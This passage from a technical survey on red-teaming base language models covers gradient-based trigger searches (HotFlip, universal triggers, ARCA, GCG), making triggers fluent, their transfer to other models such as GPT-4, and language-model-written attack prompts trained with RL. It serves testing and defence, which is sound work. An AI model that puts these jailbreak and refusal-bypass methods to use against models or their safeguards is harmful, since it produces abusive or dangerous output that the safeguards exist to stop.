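| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.227 | 0.205 | 0.238 | 0.223 |
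| Mistral 7B | 0.701 | 0.758 | 0.705 | 0.661 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.231 | 0.217 | 0.249 | 0.245 |
| TinyLlama | 0.070 | 0.059 | 0.069 | 0.066 |

The scores differ about tenfold between attackers but hardly at all between defenders. Hardy and colleagues suspect that Mistral's attacks work so well because its pretraining, unlike Llama's, had no safety measures. But as a defender, Mistral had the lowest score against three of the four attackers. The simplest explanation is that all four base models continue the same text in much the same way, so the score depends mostly on what the attacker wrote. Someone who attacked each model only with its own trained copy would conclude that Mistral is far more dangerous than TinyLlama, which the rest of the table doesn't support.

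Hardy and colleagues give three reasons for preferring likely prompts. Such prompts get past filters that reject high-perplexity text, are more likely to come up in ordinary use, and should be more useful as examples of what to avoid in later safety training. The second reason is especially strong for base models. A base model generating a long text conditions on what it has already written, so it can write the attacking passage itself and then continue from it.

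The evidence for the third reason is thin. Hardy and colleagues trained GPT-2 to prefer ordinary continuations to their attacker's text, and its average unsafety score fell from 0.082 to 0.046 on one set of attacks and from 0.160 to 0.076 on another. But they fine-tuned the model after pretraining and didn't compare the result with training on unlikely attacks, so the attacks' likelihood may not explain the lower scores.

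The weight γ may be the most useful part of the method for testers. Hardy and colleagues varied it from 0 to 1 and got a curve of success rate against perplexity. The curve is more informative than a success rate at one arbitrary perplexity limit, because readers can choose the point that fits their use. Anyone who compares models this way should measure perplexity with a separate model rather than the defender. A model trained on filtered data will probably give abusive text a lower probability, so if each defender is used to score its own prompts, the same prompt can be allowed for one model but not for another.

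### Openings instead of requests

Chatbot tests consist of requests, which a base model may not try to carry out. The tester can add a chat format that labels the user's and assistant's turns, but the format then affects the results. The LessWrong post *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models tested this way refuse some of 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a standard set of such requests. For the first LLaMA model, the test left out the usual introductory line about a helpful assistant, in case that line influenced the model. One commenter suggested that the refusals come from the training data, since recent pretraining corpora contain ChatGPT output and instruction-following examples. If so, a request-style test partly measures how much chat text the corpus contained.

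A completion-style test avoids this by giving the model the beginning of a text. For example, the harmless request "How do I make lentil soup?" could become "To make lentil soup, first heat the oil and". Maini and colleagues published their rewritten requests as a benchmark for base models. They point out that developers can use these prompts to monitor safety during pretraining because the prompts need no chat format.

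The opening should make the subject clear without supplying any of the dangerous information, and it should leave room for a good continuation, such as a warning or a change of direction. The soup example leaves little room because it breaks off in the middle of an instruction, which almost any fluent continuation has to finish. The scorer also has to distinguish text that gives usable instructions from text that only discusses the subject, such as a news report about a crime. Some interventions may look weaker than they are, because a model that learned from dialogues to refuse may not do so when the prompt looks like the third paragraph of a manual.

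Completion-style prompts are deliberately harmful, so they break the rule that prompts must be harmless. They test whether a model steers away from a harmful opening, while a search over harmless prompts tests whether a harmless opening can lead to a harmful continuation. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other. The benchmark is also a fixed list of prompts, so the 44 percent attack success rate that Maini and colleagues found for their conventionally pretrained model is an average over that list, not a worst case. A search could use the same openings as starting points.

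### When the search finds the scorer's mistakes

Any search for high scores also favors text that the scorer wrongly rates as harmful. For example, a search that maximizes Korbak and colleagues' count of personal data could easily settle on a prompt that elicits a harmless list of mayors.

Even a good scorer produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose 5 of 10,000 continuations are harmful, and the scorer catches 80 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It will flag 4 harmful continuations and about 100 harmless ones. A search that keeps the highest-scoring prompts and builds on them will mostly build on false alarms.

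An optimizer can make this much worse. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) trained BERT and RoBERTa text classifiers on human-written comments and on machine-generated statements about minority groups, then attacked each of the four resulting classifiers on 7,400 texts. The attack uses the classifier's gradients to find small changes to the numerical form of the input, then swaps in the nearest real tokens. It fooled the classifiers on 33 to 69 percent of the texts. Furniturewala and Zubiaga also report that accuracy fell from around 80 percent to nearly zero, but that figure seems to cover only the texts where the attack succeeded.

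The errors went in both directions. An insulting comment passed as non-toxic after the attack replaced one noun, and a mild complaint about the American immigration system became toxic when "USA" changed to "us." The second kind of error, which inflates the worst-prompt score in a search on a base model, was very common. Only 583 of the 7,400 human-written comments were toxic, but the attack on the BERT classifier succeeded 5,026 times, so at least 4,443 of the successes were harmless comments that the classifier called toxic. These attacks edited the text directly. A search on a base model can change the text only through the prompt, so the classifier's errors should be harder to find, but the selection pressure is the same.

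Making the scorer more resistant to attack helps only partly. When Furniturewala and Zubiaga switched off the two most vulnerable attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) in each classifier, accuracy on the attacked texts rose from about zero to between 29 and 73 percent.

A second scorer that plays no part in the search is a better safeguard. Furniturewala and Zubiaga tested Llama Guard 2, a larger safety classifier, on statements about minority groups that had been altered to fool the first scorer. Of the harmless statements altered to look toxic, 15 percent or fewer also fooled Llama Guard 2, compared with 31 to 42 percent of the toxic statements altered to look harmless. A second scorer therefore seems better at clearing false alarms than at catching harm that the first one missed. The altered comments fooled Llama Guard 2 even less often, but this is weak evidence,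 because its categories don't cover ordinary rudeness and it missed most toxic comments anyway. A direct attack on Llama Guard 2 succeeded 80.5 percent of the time, so a second scorer is useful only as long as the search doesn't optimize against it.

In the example with 104 flagged continuations, suppose the second scorer confirms 80 percent of the real cases and repeats 10 percent of the first scorer's false alarms. About 13 continuations remain, of which 3 are harmful. That is still a poor result for an automatic test, but a person can read 13 texts in a few minutes. The readers should have a written definition of harm and shouldn't see the scores or the model names. They should also read a random sample of low-scoring continuations to look for harm that both scorers missed. If the readers reject most of the top results, the tester has to fix the scorer and run the search again. Deleting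 those results and reporting the next ones down isn't enough, because the same scorer errors led the search to those too.

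## Searching over tokens with gradients

Anyone with a model's weights can calculate how each token of a prompt affects the probability of a harmful continuation, and use the result to choose the next prompt to try. Wallace and colleagues found their gibberish trigger for GPT-2 this way, and Bhargava and colleagues found many of their short prefixes with a later version of the method. All these methods estimate, with little compute, how replacing one token with another would change that probability, then run the model on the most promising replacements.

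### Why a token can't move a little

Before a model processes a token, it looks up the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents it (768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2). The searcher defines a loss that falls as the harmful text becomes more probable. The gradient of the loss shows how fast the loss changes as each number in an embedding changes. An attacker can use gradient descent on a picture, repeatedly changing every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, because the result is still a picture. But a vocabulary has a fixed set of embeddings, and a small step along the gradient from one of them produces a list of numbers that matches no token.

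One could take the step anyway and round to the nearest token. A small step usually rounds back to the old token, and a large one may round to a token that lies in a different direction from the step. Wallace and colleagues tried a version of this and found that it converged more slowly than the swaps described below.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared step-and-round with gradient-guided swaps on a classifier of movie reviews. The goal was to find three words that would make the classifier call a positive review negative when placed before it. The classifier was right about 91 percent of the positive reviews without a trigger, 68 percent after step-and-round, and 9 percent after gradient-guided swaps. Drawing words at random and keeping the ones that worked best lowered accuracy almost as far, to 11 percent. The search could use openly negative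 words, which random draws soon find. Harmful continuations are usually harder to reach, but a tester should still run a random search with the same number of model calls to see how much the gradient adds.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

*HotFlip* (2017) used the gradient to choose among real replacements, in attacks on a classifier that read text one character at a time. The estimate for a single swap is

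change in loss ≈ (new embedding − old embedding) · gradient

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the current token is at (0, 0), and the gradient there is (0.5, −1). A candidate at (1, 0) scores 1 × 0.5 + 0 × (−1), or +0.5. One at (0, 1) scores −1, and one at (−1, 1) scores −1.5. The searcher wants a lower loss, so the last candidate ranks first.

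The estimate takes little compute because one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients, covers every position in the prompt. Each possible swap then takes one dot product. With 20 adjustable tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 640,000 single swaps, far too many to run through the model at every step.

The estimate also assumes that the loss changes linearly, which is accurate only close to the current embedding. Suppose the true loss at a point (x, y) is 3 + 0.5x − y + x² + 0.25y². Its gradient at (0, 0) is (0.5, −1), as before, but the squared terms make the actual changes in loss differ from the estimates.

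| Candidate | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | −0.75 |
| (−1, 1) | −1.5 | −0.25 |

The candidate that ranked first is a much smaller improvement than the one at (0, 1). With a little more curvature, it would have been worse than the token it replaced. Errors like this are common because the dot product grows with distance, so the ranking favors tokens far from the current one, where the linear approximation is least accurate.

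For this reason, practical searches use the gradient only to make a shortlist. They then run one forward pass on each shortlisted prompt and keep the one with the lowest actual loss. When Wallace and colleagues attacked a sentiment classifier, testing several candidates per position instead of only the top-ranked one greatly improved the results. Because the shortlist doesn't need to be exact, *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the backward pass with a gradient that a trained predictor estimates from the model's internal state. It still computes the actual loss for each shortlisted prompt, so a poor estimate can waste a step but can't make a bad swap look good.

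### The universal-trigger search

Wallace and colleagues wanted a trigger that would make GPT-2 write racist text whatever the user typed after it. They pointed out that a good language model continues its input grammatically, so no trigger can force one exact sentence after every input. They therefore aimed at a set of target texts with similar content. If y is a target text, yᵢ its i-th token and t a user's input, the search minimizes

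the average over y and t of Σ log(1 − p(yᵢ | trigger, t, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁))

Each term falls as the target token becomes more probable. Raising a token's probability from 1 to 2 percent lowers the published loss by only 0.01, while raising it from 98 to 99 percent lowers it by 0.69. Other searches usually minimize −log p instead, which swaps these two amounts, so they concentrate on the least likely tokens of the target.

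The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Choose the trigger's length and fill it with a neutral word, such as "the" repeated.
2. Place the trigger before a batch of inputs and average the gradient at each trigger position over the batch.
3. At each position, rank the whole vocabulary by the swap formula and keep the top 20 or so tokens.
4. At the leftmost position, measure the actual loss for each of these tokens and keep the five best triggers. At every later position, combine the five saved triggers with that position's 20 tokens, measure all 100 results, and again keep five.
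5. Return to step 2 with the best trigger, and stop when no swap lowers the loss.

Step 4 is a beam search. It saves five triggers instead of one, so a token that looks second-best at first can still end up in the final trigger if it fits well with the tokens after it. With six positions, one pass measures 520 of roughly 10^28 possible triggers. Beam search made little difference in attacks on text classifiers but helped substantially in attacks on systems that answer questions about a passage.

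Averaging over inputs is meant to make the trigger universal, since a token that helps after only one input contributes little to the average. In the GPT-2 experiment, Wallace and colleagues began with racist tweets as targets and other tweets as inputs, but later found that the inputs were unnecessary. They got similar results using only 30 handwritten racist statements as targets. A few dozen target texts may therefore be enough to start a search, but the tester still has to check the resulting trigger on varied inputs.

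The published trigger has six tokens. When Wallace and colleagues read 100 samples from the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 used in the search, 63 contained an explicitly racist statement and 98 were offensive or at least about race. One word in the trigger names a racial group, which raises the echo problem, but that word alone led to explicit racism in only 2 of 100 samples. With the full trigger, the 345-million-parameter version produced explicitly racist text 58 percent of the time, and its text was more fluent. With about 100 samples, the five-point difference between the two models could easily be chance. The samples the paper prints from the larger model used top-k decoding with k = 10, so the rate under full sampling may differ.

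These are small models from 2019, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. A more lasting observation is that searches from different starting points ended with similar losses. Many different triggers therefore worked about equally well, and blocking the published one would have left the others.

### Searching for the prompt and the output together

The universal-trigger search needs target texts, and a tester might choose a rude phrase that the model almost never writes when it would readily write a different one. The search would then probably fail, and the tester wouldn't learn about the phrase that would have worked.

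Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, addressed this by letting the search change the output as well as the prompt. Their algorithm, ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent), looks for a prompt x and an output o that maximize

φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

The function φ describes the behavior the tester is looking for. For example, it can be high when the prompt contains no toxic words and the output does. The second term, with weight λ, keeps the output realistic. Without it, the search would pair a clean prompt with a toxic output the model would never produce. If p(o | x) is above 0.5, every token of o must also have a probability above 0.5 given the prompt and the tokens before it, so greedy decoding is certain to produce o. In practice, greedy decoding often produced o even when p(o | x) was much lower.

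ARCA goes through the tokens of the prompt and the output one at a time. An output token affects log p(o | x) in two ways. The model has to predict it from the earlier tokens, and it is then part of the context for predicting the later ones. The ordinary swap formula fails for output tokens because the gradient at a token's embedding captures only the second effect. The last output token has no later tokens to affect, so its gradient is zero and every candidate gets the same score. In the ferry example, the formula couldn't distinguish "noon" from "midnight," even though a single forward pass gives their exact probabilities, 50 and 5 percent. ARCA therefore takes the prediction term from a forward pass and uses the gradient only for the effect on later tokens.

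ARCA also averages the gradients at 32 randomly chosen tokens instead of using only the gradient at the current token. Jones, Dragan and colleagues conjecture that this better approximates the loss far from the current embedding. The algorithm evaluates the 32 top-ranked tokens exactly and keeps the best one. It stops when greedy decoding produces the output and φ is high enough, or after 50 rounds.

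The experiments used two base models, GPT-2 (762 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). In some experiments, the researchers fixed the output in advance and measured how often each method found a prompt that produced it. These outputs were toxic comments of one to three tokens and the names of the 100 US senators. Prompts could not share tokens with the output, which ruled out simple copying. The comparison included AutoPrompt, a 2020 method that uses the ordinary swap formula.

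| Fixed output | Model | ARCA | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments of three tokens | GPT-2 | 58% | 29% |
| Senators' names, any prompt tokens | GPT-2 | 72% | 58% |
| Senators' names, lowercase prompts only | GPT-2 | 55% | 30% |
| Senators' names, any prompt tokens | GPT-J | 58% | 50% |
| Senators' names, lowercase prompts only | GPT-J | 41% | 26% |

The top row counts only comments for which at least one run of some method found a prompt. Over all 592 three-token comments, every method failed more often than it succeeded. Some of those comments may be impossible to produce with any prompt, but a failed search doesn't show which ones. Because the outputs in the toxic-comment test were fixed, ARCA's lead there comes from averaging the gradients. A third method, GBDA, gives every token in the vocabulary a probability at each position, adjusts those probabilities by gradient descent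 and then picks the most likely token for each position. Its success rate was 4 percent on the three-token comments and at most 5 percent on the senators.

ARCA and AutoPrompt differed more in the joint search. Jones, Dragan and colleagues searched for pairs in which every prompt token had a toxicity probability below 1 percent and at least one output token was above 50 percent. ARCA reliably found such pairs on both models, for every prompt and output length tested. AutoPrompt, which used the incomplete gradient for output tokens, never found one.

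The toxicity score in this test was the sum of a separate score for each token. The researchers had tried neural toxicity classifiers, but the search returned non-toxic text that the classifier scored as toxic. A token-by-token score is harder to exploit this way, but it can't detect a hostile phrase made of harmless words. Several of the prompts printed in the paper already lead toward an accusation against a named celebrity, and the outputs were only a few tokens long. ARCA is therefore better suited to finding short, surprising completions than to showing that a base model will write a page of abuse.

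### How GCG chooses its swaps

The most widely used method today comes from research on chat models. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which adds a suffix to a request and minimizes

−log p(target | request, suffix)

With the paper's settings, the suffix has 20 tokens and each step works like this:

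1. Compute the gradient at all 20 positions.
2. At each position, list the 256 tokens with the lowest estimated loss. This gives 20 × 256, or 5,120, possible swaps.
3. Draw 512 of these swaps at random, each changing one token at one position.
4. Run the model on all 512 resulting prompts and keep the one with the lowest actual loss.

GCG leaves out the "old embedding" part of the swap formula, which is the same for every candidate at a given position and so doesn't affect their ranking. Over 500 steps, the search tests 256,000 prompts and computes 500 gradients for one target, and a tester should report both numbers as part of the search budget. In the published algorithm, the best of the 512 prompts tested at each step replaces the current one even if its loss is higher. The loss can therefore go up between steps, so the tester should save the best suffix found so far instead of taking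 the last one.

AutoPrompt differs from GCG mainly in that it picks one position at each step and tests swaps only there, so it can miss better swaps at other positions. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tests per step and used them to try to make chat models produce 100 harmful strings word for word. GCG succeeded on 88 percent of the strings for Vicuna-7B and 57 percent for Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 25 and 3 percent for AutoPrompt. Tests with AutoPrompt alone would have suggested that the Llama model almost never produces such strings, so a low success rate may only reflect a weak search.

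| Method | Tokens it can change | Where it takes the gradient | What it tests exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | A trigger before the input | At the current tokens | About 20 swaps per position for each of five saved triggers |
| AutoPrompt | One position per step | At the current token | The best-ranked swaps at that position |
| ARCA | The prompt and the output, one position at a time | At 32 random tokens, averaged | The 32 best-ranked swaps at that position |
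| GCG | A suffix or a whole prompt | At the current tokens | 512 swaps drawn from all positions |

GCG also has a universal version, which optimizes one suffix for several requests by summing their gradients and losses. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues found this more effective than optimizing for all the requests at once. The sums can also include several models, as long as they split text into the same tokens.

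### Choosing a target for a base model

The target in GCG is usually a sentence agreeing to the request. Zou and colleagues reason that a chat model that starts by agreeing will normally go on to comply. A base model hasn't learned to refuse, so there is less to gain from making it agree. Someone testing a base model should use the openings of harmful texts as targets, or a varied set of short texts like the 30 statements in the GPT-2 experiment.

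Even in chat models, reaching the target doesn't guarantee harm. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a universal GCG search over 25 harmful requests. Two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models agreed to help but then wrote about unrelated subjects such as fitness. Their average harm scores were 0.049 and 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same attack scored 0.286 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

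The loss is also a poor guide to the elicitation probability. Suppose a 16-token target has an average loss of 0.1 per token. The chance of sampling that exact text at temperature 1 is e^(−1.6), or about 20 percent, although greedy decoding may produce it every time. The elicitation probability could be much higher if most of the other continuations are harmful too, or barely higher if the trigger has only made the model recite one sentence. After the search, the tester should sample fresh continuations with the stated decoding settings and score those. If nearly all the harmful ones repeat the target, we learn more about the optimizer than about what the model tends to write.

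### Making triggers fluent

None of these losses rewards readable prompts, so the results are usually gibberish. Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, added a term for the trigger's own probability:

Σ log p(target) + Σ log p(trigger)

Both sums run over tokens, and the search maximizes their total. The attack targeted DialoGPT, a dialogue model. With the added term, the triggers' average perplexity, as measured by GPT-2, fell from about 10 million to about 10,000. Ordinary DialoGPT conversations had a perplexity of about 39, so a simple filter would still catch the triggers.

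The same researchers got much closer with a mixed method. They used the gradient search to find single-token triggers, gave each one to the dialogue model along with the conversation so far, and had the model write whole sentences. They used the most toxic sentence as the attack. These attacks had a perplexity of about 160, and human raters found them more fluent and relevant than the other two kinds. According to the raters, each of the three kinds drew toxic replies in around 20 percent of conversations.

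The echo problem may explain much of this success. When Mehrabi and colleagues picked the least toxic sentence instead of the most toxic one, the attack was the weakest of those they tried. Adding the fluency term to the ordinary search also made its triggers more toxic, which probably helps to explain why they worked. A search with a fluency term should therefore also limit the toxicity of the prompt, or it may produce abusive prompts instead of gibberish.

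The movie-review experiment has a similar weakness. Arockiaraj and colleagues filtered candidate triggers by part of speech and penalized high perplexity, which produced grammatical phrases that fooled the classifier on most reviews. But the phrases were plainly positive or negative descriptions, and adding a scathing phrase to the start of a review really does make it more negative. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by banning sentiment words. With three-word triggers, their classifier still correctly labeled about 29 percent of positive reviews.

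ARCA found more natural prompts when it audited a better model. Jones, Dragan and colleagues used GPT-3 to measure the perplexity of the prompts found in the toxic-comment experiments. The log perplexity of prompts found on GPT-J was 0.6 to 5 points lower than that of prompts found on GPT-2, so their perplexity was lower by a factor of about 2 to 150. The search did not optimize for naturalness. The prompts may have been more natural on GPT-J because a better model responds more to meaning, so meaningful words help the search more. But two models are too few to establish a trend.

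### When a trigger works on another model

A trigger can carry over to new inputs on the same model or to a different model. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) calls these intra-model and inter-model transfer. Inter-model transfer would let testers search on a small model and reuse the results on a large one, saving them a great deal of work. It would also make public weights more dangerous, because an attacker could use them to prepare attacks on models available only through a company's website.

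Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chat models, and tested whether they transferred to other models on 388 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 complied with 86.6 percent of the requests and GPT-4 with 46.9 percent, compared with 1.8 and 8.0 percent without a suffix. A request counted as a success if any of four suffixes worked. The best short suffix alone reached 47.4 percent on GPT-3.5. Claude 2 complied with only 2.1 percent of requests. The researchers suggest that the attacks may have worked well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna's training data came from ChatGPT. In one run, transfer improved during the first half of the search and then declined while the loss on the source models continued to fall, which suggests that the suffix had begun to fit peculiarities of those models.

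Later work found that transfer is much less reliable. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, optimized suffixes on the same kinds of models and tested them on 13 open chat models. They measured the gain, the attack success rate with the suffix minus the rate without it. Vicuna suffixes transferred to some models, such as Koala-7B, but the average gain was close to zero on all six models trained on comparisons between better and worse responses (preference training). Suffixes didn't even transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-Chat. Two other attack methods gave similarly uneven results.

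The two papers' results are compatible. When Meade and colleagues repeated part of the original experiment with the same settings, they got similar rates on the models both papers tested. They attribute the different conclusion to the wider range of models in their study. Preference-trained models were also hard to attack directly. Three suffixes optimized on Llama-2-13B-Chat itself gave an average gain of only 4 percentage points, so there was little success to transfer.

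Neither paper settles the question for base models. All 13 models in the later study had instruction training, and the resistant ones also had preference training, which base models lack. The earlier paper reports that its suffixes broke Pythia-12B, which comes from a family of base models. But it used a conversation format, and just asking Pythia to begin with an agreeable phrase also worked nearly 100 percent of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the suffixes were effective.

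More direct evidence comes from older models. The universal trigger transferred from the small GPT-2 to the next larger one, as described above. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, found that it also made OPT-350M, a base model from Meta, write racist text, but they gave no rate. Jones, Dragan and colleagues gave davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, 100 ARCA prompts that GPT-2 had completed with toxic comments. Half of the prompts produced the same first token as they had with GPT-2, and 20 percent produced toxic text. OpenAI used similar names for base and instruction-trained versions of GPT-3, so davinci-002 may not have been a base model.

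The gain is also useful for base models, since they often write some harmful text without any trigger. But Meade and colleagues set negative gains to zero. This hides triggers that reduce harm and slightly raises the average, so a tester should keep the negative values.

Comparing base models using triggers found on only one of them is unfair because triggers transfer unevenly. That model will tend to look worst because the search used its gradients. As with ASTPrompter's attackers, it is better to run a separate search on each model with the same budget, then test every trigger on every model.

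### A geometric explanation

Subhash and colleagues proposed that gibberish triggers work because the model represents them internally in the same region as the harmful text the search targeted, so it continues roughly as if it had read such text. This would connect triggers to the mixture account of harmful prompts, since a few strange tokens could have the same effect as several sentences from an abusive forum.

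To test the idea, they took variants of the GPT-2 trigger, the racist texts the search had aimed at, other racist texts, and harmless sentences on various subjects. They represented each text by averaging GPT-2's final-layer vectors over its tokens, then reduced the number of dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbors together. The triggers ended up close to both groups of racist text and farther from the harmless sentences, including positive ones about racial groups. The result held for reductions to between 3 and 250 dimensions and for several measures of distance.

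This is weaker support than it seems. Subhash and colleagues warn that reducing the dimensions may give an incomplete picture. Using the final layer is also a problem, because the model computes its next-token probabilities directly from it. A trigger that makes racist words likely will tend to have final-layer vectors like those of racist text, regardless of why it works. Finding the same closeness in earlier layers would be more informative.

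Two other triggers, one about vaccines and one about a flat Earth, fit the theory only partly. They lay close to texts on both sides of the argument, and the model sometimes continued with text supporting vaccination or a round Earth. These triggers seem to have captured a topic more than an opinion. Only 6 of the 24 orders of the racist trigger's four words produced coherent racist text, and the word naming a racial group came last in five of those. Replacing that word with each of 100 random English words produced problematic text in only five cases, so the trigger's effect depended partly on an ordinary, meaningful word.

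The geometry might also explain transfer. Models trained on similar text with the same tokenizer could place the same gibberish in similar regions. Subhash and colleagues observed transfer among models that share a tokenization method, but they describe the reason as an open problem. Zou and colleagues also found transfer between chat models with different vocabularies, so a shared vocabulary isn't always necessary. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* examines transfer using a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful and on harmless prompts. That approach suits models trained to refuse, so it is less likely to explain transfer between base models.

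### Few recent runs on base models

Few published searches from 2025 and 2026 use gradients to look for harmful text in current base models. Most recent work with GCG concerns chat models and their refusals. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) comes closer by studying how optimized prompts work inside 17 models. It finds that these prompts depend on nouns and punctuation about as much as natural prompts do, but its experiments examine the prompts' structure, not harm.

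A tester can therefore use the algorithms from this literature but can't assume the same success rates. The best rates for harmful text from base models come from GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are old and small, and the rates for newer models mostly measure how well a search overcomes refusal training. It makes sense to try the search first on a small base model and on harmless targets, such as the senators' names, to check that the code works before interpreting a low success rate on the model of interest.

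## Using a language model to write the prompts

Gradient search needs the model's weights and usually produces gibberish prompts. A tester who can only sample from the model, or who wants prompts that a person might type, can use a second language model to write the prompts. The tester samples prompts from this red-team model, gives each one to the model under test and scores the continuations. This method doesn't need gradients from the tested model or the scorer, so the scorer can be a neural classifier or a few lines of code that look for phone numbers.

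In 2022, Perez and colleagues developed four ways of using a language model to write prompts and tested them on their chatbot, a prompted version of Gopher. The chatbot was closer to a base model than to a modern assistant, although the dialogue format made it answer questions instead of continuing documents. Gopher also served as the red-team model. A smaller version of Gopher, fine-tuned on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, estimated the probability that a reply was offensive.

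### Four ways to write questions

Zero-shot generation works because a base model will continue a list. Perez and colleagues gave the red-team model the heading of a list of questions to ask someone, followed by the number 1, and kept what it wrote up to the first question mark. They repeated this until they had half a million different questions. The heading didn't ask for anything offensive, and most of the questions were small talk about work, family and hobbies. Still, 3.7 percent of all the questions drew offensive replies, which gave the researchers 18,444 examples to learn from.

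Stochastic few-shot generation puts five of the earlier questions into the list before the red-team model writes the next one. It picks these examples at random, giving each question the weight

exp(score / T)

where the score is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive. The temperature T controls how strongly the draw favors high scores and has nothing to do with the decoding temperature. For a pool of just three questions, the chance of drawing each one as the first example would be as follows.

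| Score | Weight at T = 0.1 | Chance at T = 1 | Chance at T = 0.1 | Chance at T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8,103 | 47.2% | 98.2% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 148 | 31.6% | 1.8% | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 21.2% | 0.03% | almost 0 |

Most questions in a real pool are harmless, so T matters even more. Suppose 4 percent of the pool scores 0.9 and the rest scores 0.05. At T = 1, about 9 percent of the examples would come from the high-scoring group, but at T = 0.1 more than 99 percent would. Perez and colleagues used 0.1 in their main experiment.

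Supervised training fine-tunes the red-team model on the questions that drew offensive replies. Perez and colleagues made only one pass over 90 percent of those questions, to keep the model from memorizing them.

Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from that fine-tuned model. The model writes a question and receives a reward based on the reply, and training adjusts its parameters to make high-reward questions more likely. The reward is −log(1 − score), which is 0.7 for a score of 0.5, 2.3 for 0.9 and 4.6 for 0.99, so turning a likely success into a nearly certain one still raises the reward. A penalty, equal to a weight times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' distributions, discourages the model from drifting too far from the fine-tuned model.

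Perez and colleagues compared 2,598 questions from each method, to match the number of human-written questions in the conversations used to train the scorer. Self-BLEU measures how much a question's wording overlaps with the other questions, so higher values mean more repetition.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
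| Stochastic few-shot, T = 0.1 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Supervised training | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| RL, penalty weight 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| RL, penalty weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| RL, penalty weight 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
| Human adversaries | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

These rates come from one 2021 model and one classifier, so they are dated. They are also averages over each method's own questions, with one reply per question, so 42.3 percent isn't the probability that any particular prompt draws an offensive reply. To get a worst-prompt score, a tester still has to sample more replies to the most promising questions. But the few-shot result suggests that offensive replies were concentrated on some questions. If all questions had been equally likely to draw one, using the successful questions as examples shouldn't have doubled the rate.

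The column of offensive questions shows the echo problem. With few-shot generation, offensive questions drew offensive replies about 35 percent of the time and inoffensive ones about 6 percent. Lowering T makes the problem worse. With a 7-billion-parameter red-team model, going from T = 1 to T = 0.001 raised the share of offensive replies from 5.4 to 13.4 percent, but it also raised the share of offensive questions from 6.8 to 36.1 percent. Self-BLEU stayed near 33 throughout, so a tester who tracked only diversity would have missed the increase in offensive questions.

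Reinforcement learning made the questions ruder, but it also produced inoffensive questions that drew offensive replies. In the run with the weakest penalty, only 18.9 percent of the questions were offensive. Even if all of these drew offensive replies, at least 28 percent of the inoffensive questions must have done so too.

### What the questions uncovered

Because the questions were readable, Perez and colleagues could group them by subject and see how the chatbot failed. Questions in one group asked the chatbot to imagine acting without rules or consequences, and it accepted the premise. The researchers traced one offensive joke to the pretraining corpus, where it appeared 546 times. Of the 100 noun phrases in the model-written questions that most often led to offensive replies, 35 never appeared in the questions written by human adversaries.

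Perez and colleagues used the same half-million questions to test for a different harm, leaking training data. They found 1,709 replies that shared 13 consecutive words with a training document. In 821 of these, the sequence occurred only once in the corpus, so text doesn't have to be common to leak.

They also changed the heading of the list to ask for particular personal details, and generated 100,000 questions for each type of detail. Replies to the phone number questions contained 2,790 different numbers, of which 479 were in the training data. Replies to the email questions contained 5,696 different addresses, of which 749 were in the training data. The rest were apparently invented. A pattern-matching scorer can't distinguish invented details from leaked ones, so a tester who wants to measure leaks needs access to the training data.

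Perez and colleagues also let the red-team model and the chatbot talk for up to 16 turns. With the adversarial methods, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. A base model may likewise become more offensive as it writes a long document. That possibility strengthens the case Hardy and colleagues made with ASTPrompter for using likely prompts.

### Why the prompts collapse

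In the run with the weakest penalty, 78 percent of the questions contained the word "invisible." Asking what someone would do if nobody could see them often worked, so the model kept generating versions of that question. Researchers call this mode collapse. It makes a search look successful even though the search covers very little, since many versions of one question expose only one weakness.

Collapse follows from what the training maximizes. Suppose prompt A elicits harmful text 90 percent of the time and prompt B 89 percent. A red-team model that maximizes the average reward should write A every time, since each use of B lowers the average slightly. A KL penalty changes the best strategy. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the standard result that the best distribution is then

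reference probability × exp(reward / τ), rescaled to add up to one

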